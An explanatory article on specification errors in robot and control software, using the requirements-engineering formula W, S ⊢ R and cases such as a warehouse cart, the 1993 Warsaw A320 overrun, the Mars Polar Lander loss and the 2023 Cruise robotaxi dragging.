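# Specification errors in robot programs: when a machine does what it was told rather than what the programmer intended

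## What does it mean for a robot to follow its instructions and still do the wrong thing?

A specification error is a fault in the instructions people give a machine, rather than in how the machine carries them out. The robot does exactly what its instructions call for, but the result is something nobody wanted. Instructions can be anything the robot has to follow, such as program code, a formal specification, a score to maximise or a sentence in plain English. Most of the theory comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with finding out and writing down what people need a machine to achieve. The distinction matters because the repair depends on where the fault lies, which can be hard to determine after accidents such as those involving driverless taxis.

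### A cart that reverses into a person

For example, a small warehouse cart might have a single forward-facing range sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object ahead. The cart stands still while the reading is below 0.5 m and drives forward otherwise. Once it has stood still for 10 seconds, it reverses 1 m at 0.25 m/s and checks the reading again. The programmer added the reversing rule to give whoever comes to clear an obstruction room to work.

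At t = 0 a pallet blocks the aisle 0.42 m ahead of the sensor, and a person stands 0.6 m behind the cart. The cart stops. Nobody moves the pallet, so at t = 10 s the cart begins to reverse. Ignoring acceleration, it covers the 0.6 m in 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4 seconds.

| Time | Reading | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.42 m | Stops; the 10-second count begins |
| 10 s | 0.42 m | Starts to reverse |
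| 10.32 s | 0.50 m | Keeps reversing, since the next check comes only after the full metre |
| 12.4 s | 1.02 m | Strikes the person |

Like other robots, the cart works in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Sensing turns the gap between cart and pallet into a number. The program decides only by applying its rules to that number and the time the cart has spent standing still, which gives a motor command. Acting on the command moves the wheels, which changes the next reading, and the loop starts over.

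Every pass through the loop ran as the programmer designed it. For ten seconds the reading was 0.42 m and the command was to stand still. Then the reversing rule applied, and it continued to apply even after the reading rose past 0.5 m. The cart had no sensor facing backward, so the person in the aisle behind it had no effect on its inputs or commands.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, describes control software using a model from the software engineer David Parnas. The software does not directly measure or change the quantities that people care about. An input device converts some of them into data, the software maps that data to output data, and an output device converts the output into an effect. People state what they want in terms of the quantities being measured and the effects produced, but the programmer can write rules only for turning input data into output data.

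### What has to be true for the rules to work

Asked whether the cart worked correctly, its programmer could say yes and the injured person could say no, and both would have a case. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, gave an account in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997) that keeps the two answers apart. It starts from three kinds of statement:

- A requirement (R) is a statement of what people want to be true in the world. For the cart, R is "the cart never strikes a person".
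- A specification (S) is a statement of how the machine must respond to its inputs, in a form that a programmer can turn into code without knowing anything further about the world. For the cart, S is the three rules.
- A domain assumption is a belief about the world that must be true if meeting the specification is to achieve the requirement. W stands for all the domain assumptions together.

The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students drawn from the 1997 paper, sorts these statements by grammatical mood. Domain assumptions are in the indicative because they describe the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it. Requirements and specifications are in the optative, the mood of wishes, because they describe how people would like things to be because of the machine. Requirements have nothing to do with the insides of the computer. Zave has summarized the paper's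 view as being that only the environment matters for requirements.

Jackson and Zave (1995) explain in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* why a programmer cannot simply code the requirement. To serve as a specification, a requirement must mention only what the machine has access to, constrain only what the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened. "The cart never strikes a person" fails all three conditions. The cart cannot sense people behind it. Collisions depend partly on where people walk, which the cart does not control. The requirement also covers every future moment.

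A program may depend on facts about the world to do what the customer wants. Jackson and Zave's example is a turnstile at a zoo, where the customer wants entries never to exceed payments. The turnstile's computer receives no signal when a visitor enters, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. This is enough if nobody can get in without pushing the barrier and nobody can push it while it is locked. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) make the same point about a city park in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, adding the assumptions that the fence is too tall to jump over and too deep to burrow under.

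The condition for success is then

W, S ⊢ R

which reads "from W and S together, R follows". (The letter for the assumptions varies; Jackson uses E, for environment.) The symbol ⊢ stands for deducibility. In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), Jackson stresses that R has to be deducible from the other two with no further knowledge of the environment. If the argument needs one more fact, that fact belongs in W, where somebody can check it.

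For the cart, the argument needs three assumptions:

- W1: the reading equals the distance to the nearest object in the cart's path ahead.
- W2: when the reading falls below 0.5 m, the cart can stop before it touches whatever is there.
- W3: the metre of floor behind a stopped cart is still empty, because the cart has just driven through it.

The rules allow the cart to move only forward or in reverse. It drives forward only while the reading is 0.5 m or more, so by W1 its path is clear for at least half a metre, and by W2 it can stop if that changes. It reverses only over the metre of floor behind it, and by W3 nobody is there. Therefore it never strikes a person. This reasoning is valid, but R was false at t = 12.4 s because W3 was false.

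### Four places where the fault can lie

The formula separates four possible sources of a robot's unwanted behavior. Each needs a different repair, and different people can notice each one.

**R misstates what people want.** Suppose the warehouse manager had asked only that the cart never hit anything in front of it. The three rules achieve that, but the person behind still gets hurt. Godfrey and colleagues give a neater example, a railway crossing where the gate is required to be down whenever a train is in the crossing. A controller lowers the gate when an approaching train is 200 m away. If the gate takes 10 seconds to come down and no train covers 200 m in that time, the requirement is met. They then ask whether cars and pedestrians already on the tracks have time to clear, and whether the gate stops them from leaving, which the requirement doesn't address. Sometimes the people who wrote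 the requirement had formed no intention at all about the case that came up.

**W is false.** This happened with the cart, and it has happened with airliners. An aircraft must not engage reverse thrust in flight, but its software cannot directly sense whether it is moving on the runway. According to Easterbrook, a standard solution was to enable reverse thrust if and only if sensors detected the wheels turning, which assumes that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt touched down very lightly on a wet runway at Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the touchdown, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed to the accident.

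Some assumptions are safer than others. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, separates natural laws, which hold without exception, from hypotheses about conditions of use and expectations about how people will behave. Physics ensures that a cart moving at 0.25 m/s covers 0.6 m in 2.4 seconds. The assumption that the floor behind it has stayed empty is a hypothesis, and an unreliable one in a building where people walk about. An assumption can also be true in one place and false in another, or stop being true. W has to describe the world with the machine running in it, and Jackson points out that human habits are hard to predict. Workers who learn that the cart always stops for obstacles may well start cutting behind it. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the formula to machine-learning systems, lists assumptions that change over time among the common sources of failure.

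**R does not follow from W and S.** The assumptions may all be true and still not be enough to prove R. A more careful version of W3 is that the metre behind the cart is empty at the moment it stops. That is true if the cart has just driven through and nobody follows close behind. But the cart reverses ten seconds later, and a person can walk up in the meantime. Nothing in the argument supports the step from "empty when the cart stopped" to "empty when the cart reverses".

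**The program does not meet S.** The rules are fine, but the code departs from them. If the programmer types 0.05 where the specification has 0.5, the cart keeps driving at a reading of 0.42 m and probably hits the pallet. Jackson gives the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, as an example of failures caused by relatively straightforward programming errors.

A specification error can be a misstated requirement (R), a false assumption about the world (W), or a faulty argument that meeting the specification (S) will satisfy R given W. In each case, the machine can carry out S perfectly and people still do not get what they want. A program that does not meet S has an implementation fault. Jackson makes the same distinction, attributing the failure to requirements engineering when the software satisfies its specification but the results are still not what anyone intended.

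When the argument from W and S to R fails, Godfrey and colleagues let their students strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge or weaken the requirement. The warehouse could drop the reversing rule, or fit a rear sensor and add a rule for it. It could fence off the aisle, which would make W3 true. Or it could put a soft bumper on the cart and settle for "the cart never injures a person". With the existing hardware, it cannot program the cart to reverse only when nobody is behind it. Jackson discusses a similar requirement, that a lift should cancel a passenger's request if the passenger gets out early. No program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because the computer receives no information about which passenger pressed which button.

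### Broken hardware and mistaken readings

A robot can also go wrong because a part breaks. If the cart's brake jams and the cart rolls into the pallet, neither the rules nor the code caused the collision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* traces the distinction to Alan Turing, who in 1950 separated "errors of functioning", where the physical machine fails to execute its program, from "errors of conclusion", where a correctly working machine fails at the task people built it for.

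In a misperception, nothing has broken, but the robot's data misrepresent the world. For example, shiny plastic wrap on the pallet could deflect the sensor's beam, giving a reading of 3 m when the true distance is 0.42 m. The cart would then drive into the pallet, as its rules require at a reading of 3 m. The collision with the person involved neither misperception nor a hardware fault, because the reading of 0.42 m was accurate and the motor moved the cart exactly as commanded.

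These categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. A misleading reading makes W1 false, so the accident with the plastic wrap is both a misperception and a false domain assumption. Many hardware faults also make a domain assumption false, because W normally includes the assumption that the equipment works. Godfrey and colleagues make this assumption explicit in a traffic light example. They ignore power cuts because cuts are rare where they live. Where cuts are frequent, they say, the specification might provide for a backup battery to flash the lights red in every direction. Whether a dark traffic light is a hardware fault or a case the specification should have covered therefore depends on how common power cuts are in that city.

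How a fault is classified also depends on what counts as "the machine". Jackson draws the line between machine and environment according to the task. For someone writing the core of an operating system, the other programs on the same computer belong to the environment. Jackson and Zave likewise ignore the signal delay between turnstile and computer, but they would treat the cable as part of the environment if the delay mattered. A faulty sensor on the cart means that the machine does not meet S if the machine includes the sensor, but it makes W false if the machine is only the software.

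A machine can do the wrong thing even when its sensors are accurate. Van Lamsweerde's running example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to leave. Switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the brake may release while the driver sits waiting, even though the sensor has measured the engine speed correctly. Some engineers would call this misperception, since the car in effect misidentifies what the driver is doing. In terms of the formula, it is a false assumption about what a rising engine speed means.

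Whether an error counts as a false W or a broken argument depends on what was written down. If the cart's programmer wrote down "the floor behind is still empty", the error is a false assumption. If nobody wrote it down, W is true but incomplete, and R does not follow. The collision is the same either way, and investigators often cannot tell which description fits because the belief was only tacit. It seems best not to rely too heavily on this distinction.

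Learning systems also blur the line between specification errors and implementation faults. A cart with a camera may use a model trained on pictures to tell people from boxes, without any written rules for what a person looks like. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes such a model as a "learned specification derived from data" and concludes that the system may behave incorrectly even when the code is technically correct. Godfrey and colleagues observe that the specification S itself becomes informal in learned systems. If the cart mistakes a crouching worker for a box, there may be no written S that the program has violated.

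### Verification and validation

Engineers check for these faults in two ways. Verification asks whether the program meets S. Validation asks whether S is what people want.

To verify the cart's reversing rule, a tester could feed the program a reading of 0.42 m for ten seconds and check that it commands the cart to reverse 1 m at 0.25 m/s. The cart that struck the person passes this test, and the tester would report a bug if it stayed where it was instead. Verification therefore doesn't protect against a bad rule, and can even lead a programmer to restore one. Validation would mean going to the warehouse, showing the rules to the people who work there, and asking whether anyone ever walks behind a stopped cart.

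Easterbrook divides verification and validation into two checks each, and the four checks correspond closely to the four places of error. For him, verification means checking whether the program satisfies the specification, and whether the specification satisfies the requirements if the domain properties hold. Validation means checking whether the developers found and understood all the relevant requirements and domain properties. His verification is wider than the usual "does the program meet S?" because it includes the argument from W and S to R. He groups the checks this way because a computer could in principle carry out both verification checks, given precise enough statements, and the answer would not depend on anyone's opinion. Validation always involves a judgement about the real world, on which two competent people may disagree.

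Validation is also never complete. After the Warsaw accident, engineers could correct the assumption about wheels, but Easterbrook points out that they could never be sure they had found every exception. He asks what would happen if mice got into the wheel compartment and ran on the wheels during the flight. Engineers have to judge how likely each exception is and how much harm it could do, then decide whether the specification should cover it.

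### Why a specification cannot be refuted by the robot

A specification and a domain assumption can look the same, but people use them in opposite ways. The philosopher Raymond Turner explains the difference in *Computational Intention* (2020). Suppose a specification includes the sentence "after 10 seconds stopped, the cart reverses 1 m". If the cart fails to reverse, the cart is wrong, and the programmer changes the program. Now suppose a visitor who has never seen the specification watches the cart for an afternoon and writes the same sentence in a notebook as a theory of how the cart behaves. If the cart then fails to reverse, the theory is wrong, and the visitor changes the notebook. The sentence and the observation are the same in both cases, so whether the cart or the sentence counts as wrong depends on how people have decided to use the sentence.

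An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Turner's example of a customer whose computer does not meet its specification. The customer expects the manufacturer to supply one that does, and would not accept a revised specification instead. However, Pitsiladis and Stefaneas (2022) acknowledge in *A Logical Framework to Model Software Development by Multiple Agents* that, in practice, specifications can be mistaken or unrealistic, and developers sometimes respond to a mismatch by revising the specification rather than the program.

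So S in the formula W, S ⊢ R is a norm by which people judge the program, while W is a theory that evidence can refute. Turner adds that a specification usually starts as a theory too. Developers interview clients, form a hypothesis about what the clients want, and correct it when it proves wrong. Eventually they stop correcting the hypothesis and start building to it, and it has then "hardened into a rule", a phrase Turner borrows from Wittgenstein.

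The programmer based the cart's rule on a theory about the floor behind the cart that nobody had tested. The collision refuted the theory, but the program was still correct because it had met S throughout. To repair the system, the engineers have to start by giving up W3. Without W3, the argument for R no longer holds, so they have to change S. The old program counts as faulty only after that change, because it does not meet the new S.

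## Where do gaps between instructions and intention come from?

The cart struck somebody because its programmer believed that a metre of floor would stay empty. Gaps between instructions and intention can open in at least five ways:

- The program tests something it can measure in place of the fact that matters.
- A case comes up that nobody listed.
- Two rules require incompatible things.
- An action depends on more background conditions than anyone could write down.
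- Two parts of a program make different assumptions about data they share.

A single accident can involve several of these.

### A measurable condition in place of the fact that matters

An airliner has three main ways of stopping on a runway. Wheel brakes slow the wheels, thrust reversers turn the engine exhaust forwards, and ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Spoilers or reversers that opened in flight could bring the aircraft down, so the software of the Airbus A320 keeps them shut until its sensors indicate a landing. On the A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, the software tested these conditions:

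| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | At least 6,300 kg on the shock absorber of each main landing gear, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both gears |
| Thrust reversers | At least 6,300 kg on the shock absorber of each main landing gear |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main gears turning at more than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer works out |

The crew could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers. Easterbrook simplifies these conditions by saying that reverse thrust depends on turning wheels. According to Leyman's *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), one main gear on the ground and a wheel speed of 72 knots would also have released both devices. The difference between these accounts doesn't matter much for Warsaw, where the wheels failed to spin up in time.

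The pilots' flight manual was less exact, saying that armed spoilers extend "at MLG touch down", where MLG means main landing gear. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrote the manual's rules as logical conditions and recommended listing "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown" as separate variables, because the two can differ.

At Warsaw, the instructions and the intention differed for nine seconds. The crew of an earlier flight had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the Lufthansa pilots approached faster than normal, as their airline's manual allowed. The airport had told them to expect a light headwind with some crosswind, but near touchdown they had a tailwind of 15 to 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked right to counter the crosswind, and the right wheels came down first.

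| Time from first contact | Distance along runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 770 m | Right main gear touches at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 3 s | 1,028 m | Nose gear touches |
| 4 s | 1,113 m | Crew selects full reverse thrust; the reversers stay shut |
| 9 s | 1,525 m | Left main gear touches; the software releases spoilers and reversers |
| 13 s | 1,830 m | Wheel brakes begin to work |
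| 14 s | 1,900 m | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 s | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 34 s | 2,890 m | Aircraft hits an embankment |

*Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* attributes the delay to a very light touchdown, in which the left leg did not compress enough for the computer to treat it as a landing. By Leyman's figures, the aircraft weighed just under 59 tonnes, but at 152 knots its wings were still carrying an estimated 51.5 tonnes, which left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. That was enough to compress one shock absorber, but compressing both takes 12.6 tonnes. Leyman calculates that even with the wings level, the software would have waited about 4 seconds while the aircraft slowed to 143 knots.

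The wheel-speed condition could have released the spoilers sooner, but the left wheels were in the air and the right wheels were on a flooded runway. Leyman argues that the worn tyres aquaplaned, sliding on a film of water instead of spinning up.

The requirement R had two halves: the spoilers and reversers must never open in flight, and they must be available once the aircraft is on the runway. S was the set of conditions in the table. To get from S to R, the designers needed two domain assumptions:

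- If the sensors indicate a landing, the aircraft is on the runway.
- If the aircraft is on the runway, the sensors indicate a landing.

The second assumption was false for nine seconds. The software met S throughout and the devices never opened in flight, but the devices were not available when the crew needed them. Designers cannot simply relax the test, because a condition that is easier to meet on the ground may also be easier to meet in the air. On the later A330 and A340, one main gear plus the nose gear is enough to pass the test. Leyman calculates that the aircraft would have stopped before the end of the runway under that rule.

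However, many people would not put the software first. The Polish investigators gave the crew's decisions as the cause, adding that the braking design and gaps in the operating manual had affected what the crew did. Leyman, who had been responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, also leans towards speed and weather. In Leyman's model the aircraft needed 3,160 m to stop. Removing only the braking delay brings that down to 2,745 m, and removing only the excess airspeed brings it down to 2,700 m. Either change would have kept the aircraft on the runway, which was about 2,830 m long. Leyman suggests that speed is the likelier cause because it was already too high when the braking sequence should have begun, but ends by saying that it isn't profitable to single out one item. (Ladkin and a colleague later drew the accident as a graph of causes.)

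The two explanations overlap, because the speed helped make the assumption false. Leyman estimated that the braking logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots, and Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left a margin of only 3 knots in gusty weather. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway about 29 knots too fast. So W also contained an assumption about how fast pilots would land. Leyman understood from informal contacts that Airbus later added logic to reduce lift immediately on touchdown, which would put weight on the wheels sooner and make the original assumption more reliable.

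### Cases nobody listed and rules that conflict

*Specifications and Safety*, LESS Lab's slides for a university robotics course, lists rules for a robot that delivers food inside a building. An operator can send the robot a "virtual cage", a rectangle on the map that it must never leave. One question in the slides is what should happen if a new cage does not contain the robot. On one reading the robot is already breaking the rule, while on another it cannot break the rule because it cannot leave a place it was never in. Neither reading determines whether the robot should stop, drive into the cage or call for help.

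Some unlisted cases are easy to describe once they have happened. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose route planner crashed when several obstacles approached the robot. (ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used framework for building a robot out of separate programs.) The planner cleared obstacles from its map by tracing a line from one point to another, and the code didn't handle the case where the two points were the same.

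In 2007, the F-22 fighter's software malfunctioned at the international date line during the aircraft's first overseas deployment. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop asks whether the requirements should have covered crossing the date line, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the problem. Prokop thinks requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many such errors.

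The delivery robot's rules can also conflict. It must always reach its goal and never enter an exclusion zone, which is impossible if the only corridor to the customer runs through one. In that case, the list has the robot ask the user for permission to ignore the zone, but it doesn't cover a user who refuses. Other pairs of rules have no such exception. After a collision the robot must immediately stop touching the obstacle, and after an emergency stop it must immediately stop operating. If someone presses the emergency stop while the robot is pushing against their leg, the robot can't back away without breaking the second rule.

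Conflicts also undermine the formula W, S ⊢ R. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If S contains both delivery rules and W includes the fact that the only corridor runs through a zone, every statement can be deduced, including "the robot never strikes a person". The deduction is valid but worthless, since no machine could meet S in that building. A real program will still do something when it gets to the corridor. What it does often depends on which rule the code checks first, and the programmer may have chosen that order for no particular reason.

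### Why the lists stay incomplete

The obvious remedy, listing more cases, has limits. Artificial intelligence researchers ran into them early on, when John McCarthy and others tried to write down common sense as logical rules.

However many conditions a rule contains, somebody can think of another that it needs. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. In a 1980 paper on a method of reasoning called circumscription, he considered the rule that a person can use a rowboat to cross a river. The rule holds only if the boat has oars and rowlocks, they are unbroken, they fit each other, and so on. The cart's rule for reversing has the same problem. Reversing is safe only if nobody is behind the cart, no ladder is leaning on it, the floor is dry, no cable is lying across the aisle, and so on.

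McCarthy's remedy was to replace the long list with a single condition, that nothing is abnormal, and to have the program assume as little abnormality as its information allows. The program can then act without checking for every exception, and it can withdraw a conclusion when it learns of an exception. For a robot, though, "nothing is abnormal" becomes a domain assumption, which the robot can drop only if its sensors detect the exception. The cart had no sensor that could detect a person behind it, so it would still have reversed if it had reasoned this way.

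The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They were trying to prove that one person could start a phone conversation with another, and found they had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m facts that can change, they might need up to m × n such statements. A cart with three commands and 20 relevant facts would need up to 60, such as "driving forward does not change the weight of the pallet".

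Logicians have since found compact ways to say that everything stays as it was unless some listed action changes it. This solves much of the problem of writing the statements down, but it doesn't make the statement true in a place where other people are also acting. The programmer's belief that the floor behind the cart was still empty was a default assumption of this kind.

In a fenced-off factory cell, engineers may be able to list nearly everything that can happen, provided the fence stays shut. This is harder for a robot that works among people. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) cites safety researcher Nancy Leveson's list of common assumptions about control systems that are often false, including the assumption that developers can anticipate and correctly specify what the software should do in all possible circumstances.

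### Two modules and one remembered signal

Sometimes engineers know about a case, but the knowledge does not reach the programmer. NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, the day it was due to land. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, traced the probable cause to the software that switched off the descent engines.

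Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. As JPL reconstructed it, the failure went like this:

1. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. Two touchdown readings in a row set a stored variable for that leg to True.
2. At about 1,500 m the legs unfolded. In tests the jolt produced a false touchdown signal, typically lasting between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two readings in a row, and a signal between 10 and 20 milliseconds sometimes did.
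3. About a minute later, at 40 m, the software checked for sensors stuck in the touchdown position. The jolt had long passed, so every sensor looked healthy.
4. Nothing had set the stored variable back to False. The software found a healthy sensor and a stored touchdown, and shut down the engines.

The lander was then descending at about 13 m/s, and it would have hit the ground at about 22 m/s. The code that read the sensors during the descent used True to record that a leg had signalled touchdown at some point, but the code that controlled the engines below 40 m used it as a sign that the leg was on the ground now. One extra line, resetting the variable before each new pair of readings was checked, would have prevented the shutdown, and the engineers working on the next lander added it.

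A system-level requirement that should have dealt with this barred the software from using the touchdown data until 12 m above the surface, a figure later changed to 40 m. Engineers left that sentence out when they drew up the software specification from the system-level document. They kept the instruction to begin sampling early, which was meant to keep the processor load constant, so the software was reading the sensors when the legs unfolded. Even the original requirement did not mention false signals from the legs. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had revealed these signals, but when reviewers went through the touchdown code two weeks later, the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent and the reviewers did not consider the signals' effect.

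To classify this as a specification error or an implementation fault, it seems most useful to say which document the code is being measured against. The code met the software specification, which called for a landing signal after two consecutive touchdown readings from a good sensor and did not say when the readings had to occur. But it violated the system-level document because it used data from above 40 m. A University of Washington lecture slide says that each module worked as specified, and leaves open whether the problem lay in the specification between modules, the implementation or the testing.

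The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not confirm the explanation directly. But engineers twice unfolded the next lander's legs under Mars-like conditions, and both tests produced a false signal long enough to shut down the engines. The board had little doubt about the cause but could not rule out others. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts had listed premature shutdown as a possible failure, but the manufacturer's description of the software design and testing convinced them that it would not happen.

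### How often it happens

Nobody has a good figure for how often robots fail because of their specifications. The studies that exist count different things.

Lutz's study, though old, is still a useful record of where serious errors began. It covers safety-related software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing, 87 on the Voyager spacecraft and 122 on Galileo. About half (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) involved functions that were present but behaved incorrectly. The main human cause of errors other than those at interfaces was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements, and nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind involved a missing requirement. Faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them, a pattern that the Polar Lander fits well.

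Prokop examined 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace, and judged that extra code could have prevented 40% of them. Only 16% were programming errors in the traditional sense. Prokop remarks that in all 55 cases one could argue that the software "performed exactly as programmed". The same is true of software with a typing mistake, so the remark doesn't show that all 55 incidents were specification errors.

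For ordinary robots, Chen and colleagues offer the closest thing to a count of these gaps. They started with 1,402 closed bug reports from ten ROS projects, found 364 that involved interactions between components, hardware or surroundings, and analysed a random sample of 121. Of these, 83 concerned communication between the robot's programs, 18 concerned hardware and 20 concerned the environment. Many were plain coding or configuration mistakes, such as two programs using different names for the same data channel. The three categories closest to the sources described here were wrong assumptions about received data (4 bugs), hardware that differed from what the code expected (3) and unexpected environmental conditions (3), which together account for ten of the 121 bugs, or about 8%.

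This 8% is probably a poor guide to how common specification errors are. Chen and colleagues sorted bugs by what was wrong in the code, not by whether the code met its specification. They also kept only closed reports that had a bug label and an available fix. When a robot does what its specification says, a report about its behavior may never be labeled a bug, even if the result is unwelcome.

The spacecraft studies miss different kinds of errors. Lutz counted errors that testing caught, so the count would leave out an error like the Polar Lander's, which got through testing. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, observe that developers of complex systems keep discovering requirements after deployment. Prokop counted only incidents with serious consequences and credible documentation, and relied on hindsight to decide which ones extra code would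 have prevented. None of the three studies gives its count per hour of operation, so their percentages are shares of recorded errors, not failure rates. The cart's collision might not show up in any of these counts, because if the warehouse asked for a rear sensor afterwards, the developers would probably file the request as a new feature.

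## How far do rule gaps explain the failures of driverless taxis?

Driverless taxis are useful for testing the idea of specification error because their operators have to explain some of their failures to regulators. A failure probably comes from the rule if the software responded badly to a situation it had identified correctly, and from perception if it responded sensibly to a situation it had misidentified. Some of the best-documented failures involve both kinds of error.

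### A pull-over rule and a misread collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. The taxi was empty, and nobody was continuously supervising it remotely. Cruise later commissioned a report from a law firm, together with a technical analysis. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

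The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a pedestrian walked into the crosswalk against her signal. Times in the table are counted from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk and crosses the taxi's lane; taxi at 5.5 mph |
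| −5.3 s | She leaves the taxi's lane for the Nissan's; taxi at 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 s | The taxi's software loses track of her |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead; taxi at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering; taxi at 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
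| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | The taxi moves off to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts the software into a degraded mode, and the taxi slows |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

She survived with severe injuries.

The software was initially tracking the pedestrian as she crossed the taxi's lane, and the taxi sped up because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct. But California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed for the pedestrian's safety, and Koopman thinks the acceleration was probably inconsistent with that law. The acceleration is the part of the accident closest to a pure rule gap. A slower taxi would have had more time to react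 when she came back into its lane.

The software also could not handle a collision between two other road users. At −4.8 seconds, the paths it predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a crash, but it did not account for that possibility. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that the software could not represent such a crash or predict where the people involved would end up.

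After the Nissan hit her, the taxi's perception did fail. The software detected her only intermittently and last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. A cautious rule helped a little, since the software treated any unidentified object in the taxi's path as a possible pedestrian and braked for it, but the software took about half a second to give the command. According to the technical analysis, braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the impact.

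The dragging had a different cause. At the moment of impact, the taxi's body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the taxi to pull over after a side impact. The taxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. The software had sent a request for help to remote staff in Arizona, but its rules didn't require the taxi to wait for a reply, and it was already moving when they connected. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

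The taxi pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from SAE J3016, an industry document that defines levels of driving automation, and means a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that the risk need not be the lowest available. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane blocks the road and may be hit by other vehicles. However, the rule is based only on how dangerous it is to stand in each place. It treats the trip between them as harmless, which is false when somebody is under the car. Like the software that kept an airliner's reversers shut on the runway at Warsaw, the taxi followed a safety rule when the sensed condition differed from the real one.

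So the dragging depended on both a misperception and a rule. If the software had correctly diagnosed a frontal impact, the rule for side impacts would not have applied. Even with the wrong diagnosis, the taxi would have done no further harm if the rules had made it wait for staff after any collision that might have involved a person. Koopman criticises both the perception and the rule. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them, apparently because its training data contained no such images. Koopman also calls it a "problematic strategy" to move a car after any impact that might have involved a pedestrian.

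The second criticism seems more important. Car-mounted sensors are poor at detecting anything pressed against the car or underneath it, so Cruise had reason to expect some wrong diagnoses and could have chosen a rule that allowed for them. Even according to the technical analysis, an alert human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

### What "no failure found" means

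The technical analysis identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond malfunctions to functional insufficiencies. A malfunction is a departure from the design, like the cart's jammed brake or mistyped threshold. In a functional insufficiency, everything works as designed, but the design isn't good enough for the situation. ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, counts both inadequate or incomplete specifications and overly limited technical capabilities as functional insufficiencies.

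"No failure found" rules out broken parts and ordinary bugs, at least as far as the investigators could see, but it does not show whether Cruise's rules or poor perception was to blame. A classifier that was never trained on images of legs protruding from under a car may fail to recognize them while working exactly as its engineers built it, and that would still be a perception problem.

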